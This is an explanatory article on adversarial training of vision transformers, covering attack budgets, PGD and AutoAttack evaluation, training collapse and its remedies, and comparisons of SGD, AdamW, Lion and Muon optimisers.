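# Adversarial training of vision transformers: training recipes, architecture choices and the cost in clean accuracy

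## What is adversarial training, and what is different about a vision transformer?

An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to score each class on a fixed list, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs but badly on photographs that someone has altered to make them fail, even when the alteration is too small for a person to see. These altered photographs are called adversarial examples. Adversarial training is the main defence. At every training step, a program alters the pictures to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered pictures with their correct labels.

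Researchers developed adversarial training on convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters and dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s. Since 2020, the vision transformer has been a serious competitor. It cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at once. Settings that suit a transformer in ordinary training can make adversarial training fail outright, partly because of the training objective and partly because of how the network is built.

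### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness has to come with a statement of what the attacker may change, the threat model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, write the permitted changes δ to an image x as

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)=\{\delta \;:\; x+\delta\in[0,1],\ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\}.$$

With p = ∞, the most common choice, the norm is the largest change to any single value, so ε limits the change to each pixel value separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file has 256 levels in that range, so a perturbation budget of ε = 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to four levels. The usual budget is 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

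Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker is always allowed to leave an image unchanged. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, because a better attack might succeed within the same budget on images where the tested attack failed.

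### The min-max objective and the attacks inside it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that nearly everyone now uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the network puts less probability on the correct class. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted change to the image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies taking the weight gradient at the worst-case image if the loss is smooth and the worst case is exact. Neither condition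 holds in practice, but Mądry and colleagues used this gradient anyway and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily through training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so the program approximates it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

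$$x^{\text{adv}} = x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Only the sign of the gradient matters, since under the ℓ∞ limit each value has its own allowance and may as well use all of it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

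The projection Π returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest point inside it.

If a pixel starts at 100/255 and the budget is 4/255, its value must stay between 96/255 and 104/255. With three steps of 2/255 and a positive gradient each time, the first step raises the value to 102/255 and the second to 104/255. The third would raise it to 106/255, so the projection returns it to 104/255. If the gradient were negative at the third step instead, the value would fall to 102/255 and need no projection. Values must also stay within the pixel scale, so one that starts at 254/255 can rise no higher than 255/255, whatever the budget.

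FGSM would have moved this pixel straight to 104/255, the same end point as three positive steps of PGD. The two attacks can differ on a full photograph because 224 by 224 pixels contain 150,528 such values, and changing them all may change the direction of the gradient. FGSM cannot correct for this because it takes only one step. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

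They also ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture made PGD the standard attack for training, but PGD has proved less reliable as a standard for testing.

### TRADES

The min-max objective trains only on attacked images and has no setting that says how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an identity. Every robust error is one of two things: either the network misclassifies the unaltered image, or it classifies the image correctly but the decision boundary lies within reach of the attacker. Robust error is therefore natural error plus what they call boundary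 error. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big\{L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, whether or not the clean prediction was right. The second term uses no label, so it also works on unlabelled images. Its gradient is zero at its minimum, x′ = x, so the attack can't move from the clean image unless a little random noise is added first.

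The weight β (1/λ in the original notation) sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and tested with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. At β = 0.1 the network reached 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy. At β = 1 the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at β = 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 therefore added 18 points of robust accuracy and lost about 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 and lost about 5.

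### Why the choice of test attack matters

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. These attacks on the same network had the same perturbation budget and differed only in the attacker's effort.

The drop can be much larger than ten points when a defence interferes with the attack itself. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace the failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The problem with the loss is easy to reproduce by multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant. This changes none of the network's decisions, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class to almost exactly 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy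 rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network then looks robust even though it is as vulnerable as before.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as lost if any one of them succeeds.

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves whenever too few recent steps have raised the loss, and the search then resumes from the best image so far.
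- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, and pushes the image towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, again for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack is the black-box member. It makes up to 5,000 queries and searches at random, so vanishing gradients cannot stop it.

The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with the scaling trick directly. In its basic, untargeted form it is

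$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where z are the class scores and π₁ and π₃ mark the largest and third largest. A constant that multiplies every score cancels out of the fraction.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic defences. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and by more than ten points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% robust accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under the full ensemble; its paper had reported 31.4%. Models trained with plain adversarial training lost much less. One from Mądry's group fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and a TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack, so its figures are still upper limits on robust accuracy, though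 much tighter ones.

### A vision transformer from image to class

The transformer began as a network for text, where it processes a sequence of vectors that stand for words. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied it to images by making the sequence out of square patches of the picture. An image of H by W pixels divided into patches of P by P pixels has N = HW/P² patches (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*). For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches has 14 × 14 = 196 patches.

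Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map, shared by all patches, turns into a vector called a token. This first layer is called the PatchStem, and some designs replace it with a short stack of convolutions, called a ConvStem. The later layers have no built-in information about where each patch was in the image, so the network adds a learned position vector to each token. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no patch and collects the information needed for classification.

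The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks, 12 in the common ViT-B ("base") size and 24 in ViT-L ("large"). Each block does two things to the tokens z:

$$z' = z+\mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)),\qquad z''=z'+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')).$$

Attention mixes information between tokens. The block uses learned linear maps to compute a query, a key and a value from each token. It then updates each token using a weighted sum of all the tokens' values. The weights come from taking the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, scaling the results and applying a softmax. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own maps. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small two-layer network, then processes each token separately. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within each token to a standard mean and spread. The "z +" in both formulas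 is the residual connection, which means that a block adds a correction to its input. This lets gradients pass back through many blocks without vanishing. After the last block, a linear layer computes the class scores from the class token.

A convolutional network differs from this in ways that matter for attacks. Its filters typically cover three by three positions, so a layer near the input combines only neighbouring pixels, and information from distant parts of the image is combined only after many layers. In a transformer, the first block connects every patch to every other, so a change to one patch can alter all the tokens at once. A convolutional network also shrinks its grid in stages, from 224 by 224 down to 7 by 7 in a ResNet, whereas the plain vision transformer divides the image into patches once, at the start, and keeps the same 14 by 14 grid to the end.

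Vision transformers also differ from most convolutional networks in how they normalise activations. Most convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which relies on the mean and variance of the whole batch during training and on stored averages at test time. Attacked images in a training batch therefore affect how the clean images in it are normalised. Vision transformers use layer normalisation, which normalises each token of each image separately and works the same way in training and testing.

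Locality, the assumption that nearby pixels are related, is useful for images, but a transformer has to learn it from data. Ordinary training compensates with very large datasets or heavy augmentation. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) found that the usual heavy augmentation lowered robust accuracy in adversarial training.

Several variants recur in the research. DeiT uses the plain design with stronger data augmentation, and one version also learns from the outputs of a convolutional network. Swin computes attention only inside small windows, shifts the windows from block to block so that information can cross their borders, and reduces its grid in stages as a convolutional network does. XCiT uses cross-covariance attention, which is computed between feature channels rather than between tokens. ConViT initialises some of its attention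 layers to behave like convolutions, and training can then move them away from that behaviour. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network with parts taken from transformers, including layer normalisation, larger filters and a patch-wise first layer.

### Transformers without adversarial training

In 2021 several groups asked whether transformers might resist attacks without adversarial training. Shao and colleagues thought they did, to a degree. They downloaded ordinarily trained networks and ran AutoAttack on them. Plain vision transformers reached up to 59.8% robust accuracy, better than any convolutional network in the comparison. To find out why, they filtered PGD perturbations to keep only the high or only the low spatial frequencies. The transformers were less sensitive than the convolutional networks to the high frequencies, which carry fine pixel-level texture. Adding a convolutional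 front end raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, which fits this explanation. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh et al., 2021) also reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, although in one of its tests hybrids of the two did better than either.

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that transformers' early advantage in robustness was found with extremely small perturbation budgets, such as ε = 0.001 on ImageNet. That is about a sixteenth of 4/255 and only a quarter of one level in an ordinary image file, so rounding would remove the perturbation when the picture was saved. At the usual budgets, the paper reports, ordinarily trained transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks.

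Researchers also disputed whether Shao's comparison was fair. Its plain transformers were pre-trained on 14 million images, while most of its convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues trained both kinds with the same set-up in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) and found no advantage for transformers under attack. Convolutional networks that used the transformers' training recipe did about as well, though transformers still did better on unfamiliar kinds of images with no attacker involved. Shao and colleagues replied that a common set-up can favour one side, and that they had included two convolutional networks with even larger pre-training. Their objection is reasonable, but it matters little if the transformers' advantage disappears at the attack budgets people care about.

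The most direct evidence comes from Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), who attacked ordinarily trained transformers, ordinary ResNets, and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are convolutional networks with large-scale pre-training, in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. The robust accuracies below are shares of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack.

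| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, 16-pixel patches | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 56.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L, 16-pixel patches | ImageNet | 82.0% | 27.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | ImageNet | 85.3% | 60.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 77.0% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

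The networks differ widely in robustness under FGSM, but this ranking disappears under APGD. Differences between attacks may also explain some of the contradictions in the early literature. According to a summary in *MIMIR* (2023), Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ResNets were more robust than transformers of equal size under FGSM but less robust under PGD.

Mahmood and colleagues used ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, which is practically the standard 8/255. On ImageNet they used 0.062, which is close to 16/255, four times the usual 4/255. Their ImageNet zeros therefore do not by themselves prove a zero at 4/255. For that budget, the evidence here is Mo and colleagues' weaker claim that transformers have no advantage.

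The two kinds of network did still differ in one way, since attacks made on one often failed on the other. When Mahmood and colleagues altered images to fool a BiT network, ViT-L misclassified fewer than 16% of them on any dataset. The BiT network misclassified between 34% and 48% of the images altered to fool ViT-L. An ensemble of the two resisted black-box attacks well, but it failed against a white-box attack they devised that blends the gradients of both members.

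A later review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), concludes that vision transformers are as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as convolutional networks, and that early claims of greater robustness often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. It also describes attacks that alter the phase of an image's frequency components, under which ViT, DeiT and Swin lose accuracy faster than a ResNet. Transformers are relatively insensitive to fine texture, but they depend heavily on low-frequency phase information and so are vulnerable to changes in it.

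## Why does adversarial training of transformers collapse, and what keeps it stable?

Adversarial training of a transformer can fail in two ways. It can collapse, leaving the network at chance accuracy, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes and 0.1% on ImageNet. It can also stall, so that the network learns something but finishes far below what it reaches with other settings. A collapse is easy to recognise because clean and robust accuracy are equal. The network gives every image the same answer, and no attack can change that answer. A stall is harder to recognise because its low accuracy can be mistaken for the result of a weak architecture.

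Networks without attention can also collapse. Debenedetti and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with the canonical recipe (heavy augmentation, the AdamW optimiser and small weight decay), and it ended at 0.08%. Their PoolFormer-M12, a transformer-like network with average pooling in place of attention, collapsed at a weight decay of 0.5 but trained successfully at 0.05. Both networks borrow heavily from transformers, though, and older convolutional designs seem much less likely to collapse.

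### Exploding gradients and gradient clipping

The clearest case of collapse comes from Mo and colleagues, who took networks with ordinary ImageNet pretraining and trained them adversarially for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used ten-step PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and updated the weights with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The norm of the weight gradient exploded at the very beginning of training.

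Gradient clipping puts a cap on that length. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and c is the cap, the optimiser uses

$$\tilde g = g\cdot\min\Big(1,\ \frac{c}{\|g\|_2}\Big).$$

Mo and colleagues set c = 1, so a gradient of length 50 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.5 stays the same. At their learning rate of 0.1, ignoring momentum and weight decay, the first gradient would move the weights by 0.1 instead of 5. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

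| Network | CIFAR-10, no clipping | CIFAR-10, clipping | Imagenette, no clipping | Imagenette, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 10.00 / 10.00 | 85.53 / 48.33 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 91.40 / 64.20 |
| DeiT-S | 10.00 / 10.00 | 84.13 / 47.26 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 90.40 / 60.20 |
| Swin-B | 82.42 / 44.90 | 83.75 / 45.28 | 95.00 / 73.00 | 95.60 / 74.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.47 / 49.02 | 83.14 / 49.19 | 92.00 / 61.00 | 93.60 / 61.00 |
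| WideResNet-50-2 | 86.09 / 51.33 | 85.98 / 51.05 | 92.60 / 62.00 | 93.20 / 60.80 |

ViT-B and DeiT-S train only with gradient clipping. Swin-B trains with or without it and gains at most one point of robust accuracy from it, and the two convolutional networks barely change. Ordinary training code for ViT and Swin usually clips gradients, but code for DeiT does not, so someone who adapted the DeiT code for adversarial training with these SGD settings would get 10% accuracy and might well blame the architecture.

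It is less clear why the gradients explode. The sudden switch from clean images to images attacked at the full budget, almost all of which an ordinarily trained network gets wrong, cannot fully explain it. The two convolutional networks also started from ImageNet weights and met the same attack, yet they needed no clipping, so something about the plain transformer must contribute. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025), which studies ordinary training, describes two failures of attention that might be involved. In rank collapse, the attention output approaches a rank-one matrix, so all tokens become multiples of a single vector and gradients may vanish. In entropy collapse, each token puts nearly all its attention weight on very few others. Mo and colleagues measured gradients but not attention weights, so it is only a guess that either failure occurs under attack.

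Mo and colleagues' conclusion that clipping is necessary is also too broad. Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S on ImageNet to 37.90% robust accuracy with DeiT's optimiser settings, so apparently without clipping. They used AdamW with a far smaller learning rate that rose slowly at the start. Mo and colleagues report no run with a lower SGD learning rate and no clipping. A lower learning rate would have shortened the steps in those first batches, roughly as clipping does when the gradient is large, so their experiment doesn't show which of the two the plain transformer needs.

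### A gentler start

Another approach is to make the first epochs easier, for example by warming up the learning rate. In most of their runs, Debenedetti and colleagues raised the rate from 0.000005 to 0.0005 over ten epochs, then lowered it along a cosine curve. Bai and colleagues had earlier reported that DeiT-S collapsed in adversarial training with heavy augmentation, but Debenedetti and colleagues trained the same network with heavy augmentation and got 32.70% robust accuracy. They suspect that their longer warm-up made the difference, since Bai's lasted only five epochs. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not vary the warm-up alone, and the two groups also used different code.

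ε-warm-up works on the attacker's side, by raising the perturbation budget in a straight line from zero. At epoch n of a warm-up that lasts n_w epochs, the budget is

$$\epsilon_n=\epsilon\cdot\min\Big(1,\ \frac{n}{n_w}\Big).$$

If the attack budget rises to 4/255 over 20 warm-up epochs, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 1/255 at epoch 5 and up to 2/255 at epoch 10. Debenedetti and colleagues tried this warm-up on XCiT-N12, a small network with 3 million weights, because it trained without collapsing but struggled in the first few epochs. They used ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, and tested with APGD-CE, the first attack in AutoAttack.

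| Length of warm-up | None | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 30.48% | 32.86% | 33.84% | 34.88% | 34.54% |
| Clean accuracy | 48.46% | 52.04% | 54.62% | 56.10% | 56.12% |

Twenty epochs of warm-up raised robust accuracy by 4.4 points and clean accuracy by 7.6 points. Most of the benefit came from the first ten epochs, and the difference between 20 and 30 epochs is too small to mean much.

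On the full ImageNet, the gain almost disappeared. Ten epochs of warm-up raised the robust accuracy of XCiT-S12, a network with 26 million weights, from 28.70% to 29.36%. Lighter augmentation and larger weight decay then added far more. The shorter warm-up probably doesn't explain the smaller gain, because ImageNet is ten times the size of the subset, so ten epochs of it contain five times as many images as twenty epochs of the subset. More likely, the larger network had less trouble at the start of training, which left less for warm-up to fix.

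At a budget of 8/255, the same XCiT-S12 failed to train under the canonical recipe, and Debenedetti and colleagues had to add ε-warm-up to get a usable baseline. That baseline reached 54.37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after further adversarial training there. But ε-warm-up did not help ConvNeXt-T, which failed under heavy augmentation with or without it. Warm-up helps a network get through a hard start to training, but it can't help when the full task is too hard for the settings.

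### Weakening the attack through the architecture

Mo and colleagues proposed two other ways to weaken the early attacks that use the transformer's structure. Both methods apply only while PGD is producing the altered images, and the weights are then updated as usual.

Attention Random Dropping (ARD) interferes with the gradient that PGD follows. Let A be the correction that attention adds to a block's input, z′ the sum of the two, and f the rest of the block. When the attack computes how the loss depends on the pixels, it passes backwards through every block, and by the chain rule block i contributes

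$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{i-1}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z'_i}\Big(u_i\,\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial z_{i-1}}+1\Big).$$

In ordinary PGD every u is 1. ARD sets each u to 0 with probability p, which removes the gradient path through attention and leaves only the "+1" of the residual connection. The attack then uses an incomplete gradient, but the forward pass does not change. During the warm-up, p falls linearly with the epoch n, as p = 1 − n/n_w, and from epoch n_w onwards the attack is ordinary PGD.

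In ViT-B, this can disable the attack completely. The model classifies from the class token, which receives information from the patches only through attention. If all twelve blocks lose their attention path, the gradient at the pixels is exactly zero and PGD never leaves its random starting point. At p = 0.9 this happens with probability 0.9¹², or about 28%. The first batches of an ARD run therefore contain many images perturbed only by random noise.

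Perturbation Random Masking (PRM) interferes with the perturbation itself. At each PGD step it

1. picks a share k of the image's patches at random,
2. resets the perturbation on those patches to zero,
3. computes the gradient at this partly cleaned image, and
4. takes the usual step on all patches and projects the result back into the budget.

The share k falls from 1 to 0 on the same schedule as p. When k is close to 1, nearly every patch starts again from zero at every step, so its final perturbation is a single step of 2/255, a quarter of the permitted 8/255. At k = 0.5, a patch has gone about two steps since its last reset, so its perturbation can reach about 4/255. PRM is therefore close to an ε-warm-up, except that the effective budget varies randomly from patch to patch.

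Together, ARD and PRM seem to improve robust accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B had 49.06% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with neither method, 49.65% with ARD, 50.01% with PRM and 50.03% with both. Clean accuracy rose from 83.16% to 84.90%. The one-point gain in robust accuracy needs some caution, because Mo and colleagues chose the best warm-up length out of 5, 10, 15 and 20 epochs for each network and each combination of methods, and they report no repeated runs. ARD alone lowered Swin-B's robust accuracy from 46.89% to 44.38%. Their runs with the TRADES loss are somewhat better evidence, because they fixed the warm-up at ten epochs. In those runs, the two methods together raised robust accuracy from 46.25% to 47.02% for DeiT-Ti and from 45.74% to 46.36% for Swin-Ti.

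Most of ConViT-B's seemingly exceptional rise in robust accuracy, from 34.21% to 49.33%, came from fixing a failed baseline. Without ARD and PRM, ConViT-B reached only 61.54% clean accuracy, and the far smaller DeiT-Ti beat it by nine points of robust accuracy. All three sizes of ConViT stalled like this on CIFAR-10, and either method alone was enough to get them to train. On Imagenette, where plain ConViT-B trained properly, the gain was 2.6 points. ConViT-Ti also improved without either method, from 29.65% under the standard loss to 44.65% under TRADES, though Mo and colleagues also left CutMix and MixUp, two augmentations that combine pairs of images, out of the TRADES runs.

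The results on ImageNet are similar. At a budget of 4/255, the two methods raised ViT-B from 28.81% to 34.62% and Swin-B from 37.91% to 38.61%. These runs lasted only ten epochs, so a network that starts badly in the first few has little time to recover, and ViT-B is more prone to bad starts than Swin-B. The paper doesn't compare the two methods with plain ε-warm-up, which is simpler and might deliver much of the same benefit.

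### SGD, AdamW or Lion?

Researchers disagree most about the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, usually averaged over recent steps. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with small gradients still move. Lion uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount apart from weight decay. Researchers could reasonably start from either AdamW or SGD, because AdamW is the default for ordinary training of transformers and SGD is the default for adversarial training of convolutional networks.

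Mo and colleagues compared SGD and AdamW under piecewise and cyclic learning-rate schedules. The piecewise schedule keeps the rate constant, then cuts it tenfold at epoch 36 of 40 and again at epoch 38. The cyclic schedule raises the rate and then lowers it during training. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Optimiser and schedule | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Imagenette | Swin-B, Imagenette |
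|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cyclic | 46.16% | 45.20% | 66.80% | 72.40% |
| AdamW, piecewise | 46.76% | 10.00% | 59.40% | 10.00% |
| SGD, cyclic | 48.91% | 45.46% | 66.60% | 74.40% |
| SGD, piecewise | 49.06% | 46.89% | 67.00% | 74.60% |

SGD does best in every column of the table, but this doesn't justify the conclusion in Mo and colleagues' abstract that SGD is necessary. For ViT-B on Imagenette, the best SGD run beats the best AdamW run by 0.2 points. Every Imagenette figure in the paper is a multiple of 0.2, which fits a test set of 500 images, so the difference is probably one image. The schedule also matters as much as the optimiser. Swin-B needed no clipping under SGD. With AdamW, it collapsed when the learning rate stayed high for 35 epochs but trained well when the rate rose and then fell. Mo and colleagues also tried only one learning rate and weight decay for each optimiser (0.1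 and 0.0001 for SGD, 0.0005 and 0.3 for AdamW).

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used the TRADES loss to train ViT-B with two-pixel patches on CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model. They mention no pre-trained weights, so the network presumably started from random ones. With the Lion optimizer, it reached 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy. With SGD, it reached 75.06% clean accuracy, and they give no robust figure. Chance is 10%, so training with SGD stalled rather than collapsed, but the network was too inaccurate to be useful.

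Wu and colleagues also checked whether Lion alone explained their results by using it to train WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network. The network reached 67.42% robust accuracy with Lion, compared with 67.31% with SGD in earlier work. It was unstable under Lion at the learning rate that suited the transformer, so they halved the rate and doubled the weight decay. But when they trained ViT-B with SGD, they took the learning rate from a set-up designed for WideResNets, and they don't report adjusting it.

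In a third comparison, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested SGD, AdamW and Muon on CIFAR-10. Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. It decomposes the matrix's averaged gradient M as PΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which M stretches vectors in different directions. Muon then uses PVᵀ as its step, so the step is equally strong in all of those directions.

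The following figures from the three comparisons are all for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Those from Yan and colleagues come from the best checkpoint of each run. Robust accuracies are comparable within a study but not between studies, because the data and training length differ so much.

| Study | Optimiser | Initial or peak learning rate | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | SGD | 0.1 | 83.16% | 49.06% |
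| | AdamW | 0.0005 | 80.76% | 46.76% |
| Wu and colleagues | SGD | borrowed from WideResNet | 75.06% | not given |
| | Lion | 0.0001 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Yan and colleagues | SGD | 0.001 | 64.65% | 30.97% |
| | AdamW | 0.001 | 17.93% | 12.12% |
| | Muon | 0.001 | 60.66% | 30.36% |

AdamW did no better on ViT-L, reaching 12.85% robust accuracy against 34.26% for SGD and 31.79% for Muon. On the smallest of the study's three convolutional networks, AdamW trailed SGD by about six points. It trailed by less than two on the next and led by about one and a half on the largest. In this study, therefore, AdamW failed only on transformers, even though most people use it to train them.

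### What could explain the disagreement

The starting weights may explain why SGD did well for Mo and colleagues, who began from ImageNet weights, but badly for Wu and colleagues, who apparently began from random ones. Perhaps SGD can fine-tune a pre-trained transformer but not train one from scratch. Yan and colleagues trained both of their transformers with SGD, so their runs could settle this, but their algorithm allows either random or pre-trained weights and they don't specify which they used when describing the experiments. Their robust accuracy, near 31%, is closer to what Mo and colleagues got from random weights than from pre-trained ones, and if the runs did start from random weights, the explanation fails. AdamW can train a robust transformer from scratch, since Debenedetti and colleagues used it without clean pre-training and reached 41.78% on ImageNet with XCiT-S12.

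The synthetic data is a less likely cause, because WideResNet-28-10 trained well with SGD on millions of images from the same kind of diffusion model. The data would have to harm SGD training only with transformers, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

The learning rate is the most convincing explanation for Wu's SGD result. Yan and colleagues give an initial rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks and 0.001 for transformers. If the right rates differ by anything like that much, a rate chosen for a WideResNet could easily make a transformer's training fail. Wu and colleagues also do not list gradient clipping among their settings, and Mo and colleagues could not train ViT-B with SGD at all without it. Wu's result shows that SGD with a WideResNet's settings fails on this transformer, but it is poor evidence against SGD in general.

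AdamW's failure in Yan and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain by the learning rate alone. For ViT-L, they lowered the rate to 0.00005, a tenth of what Debenedetti and colleagues used, and the network still ended close to chance accuracy. The rest of the recipe also differed. Debenedetti and colleagues raised the rate slowly and then let it decline smoothly, whereas Yan and colleagues describe a piecewise schedule that holds the initial rate for the first third of training. Mo and colleagues' Swin-B also collapsed with AdamW on a piecewise schedule.

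A plausible cause of this is that AdamW estimates gradient size with a moving average, which reaches back about a thousand steps at the usual setting of β₂ = 0.999. If gradients suddenly grow, the estimate lags behind and the steps become too large. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) reports similar loss spikes in ordinary training of ViT-B without labels. Setting β₂ to 0.98, which shortens the average to about fifty steps, and clipping gradients at 0.5 largely removed the instability. The same change would be easy to try in adversarial training, where the attacks change whenever the weights do.

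Yan and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is its largest singular value. The product of these norms over all layers limits how much a small change in the input can alter the output of a simple feedforward network. A Muon step has a spectral norm of about 1, while weight decay λ shrinks the matrix a little at every step. With learning rate η this gives

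$$\|W_{t+1}\|_2\le(1-\eta\lambda)\,\|W_t\|_2+\eta(1+\bar\varepsilon),$$

where ε̄ is a small numerical error (and not the attack budget). Growth and shrinkage balance at a norm of (1 + ε̄)/λ, so a matrix that starts below this ceiling can never exceed it. AdamW has no such ceiling in their analysis.

The mathematics is sound, but it explains little about robustness. The ceiling in Yan and colleagues' experiments is about 2,200, while the largest norms they measured were between about 1 and 55, so the ceiling never limited them. The measured norms don't track robustness either. AdamW produced the largest norms on ViT-B, where it failed, but the smallest on PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network, where it was still the least robust of the three optimizers. Yan and colleagues found that robustness was more closely related to the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular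 value to its smallest. On PreActResNet-18 it stayed near 5 with Muon and SGD and rose to about 50 with AdamW. This is a correlation measured on a convolutional network, whereas the collapse that needs explaining happened on transformers.

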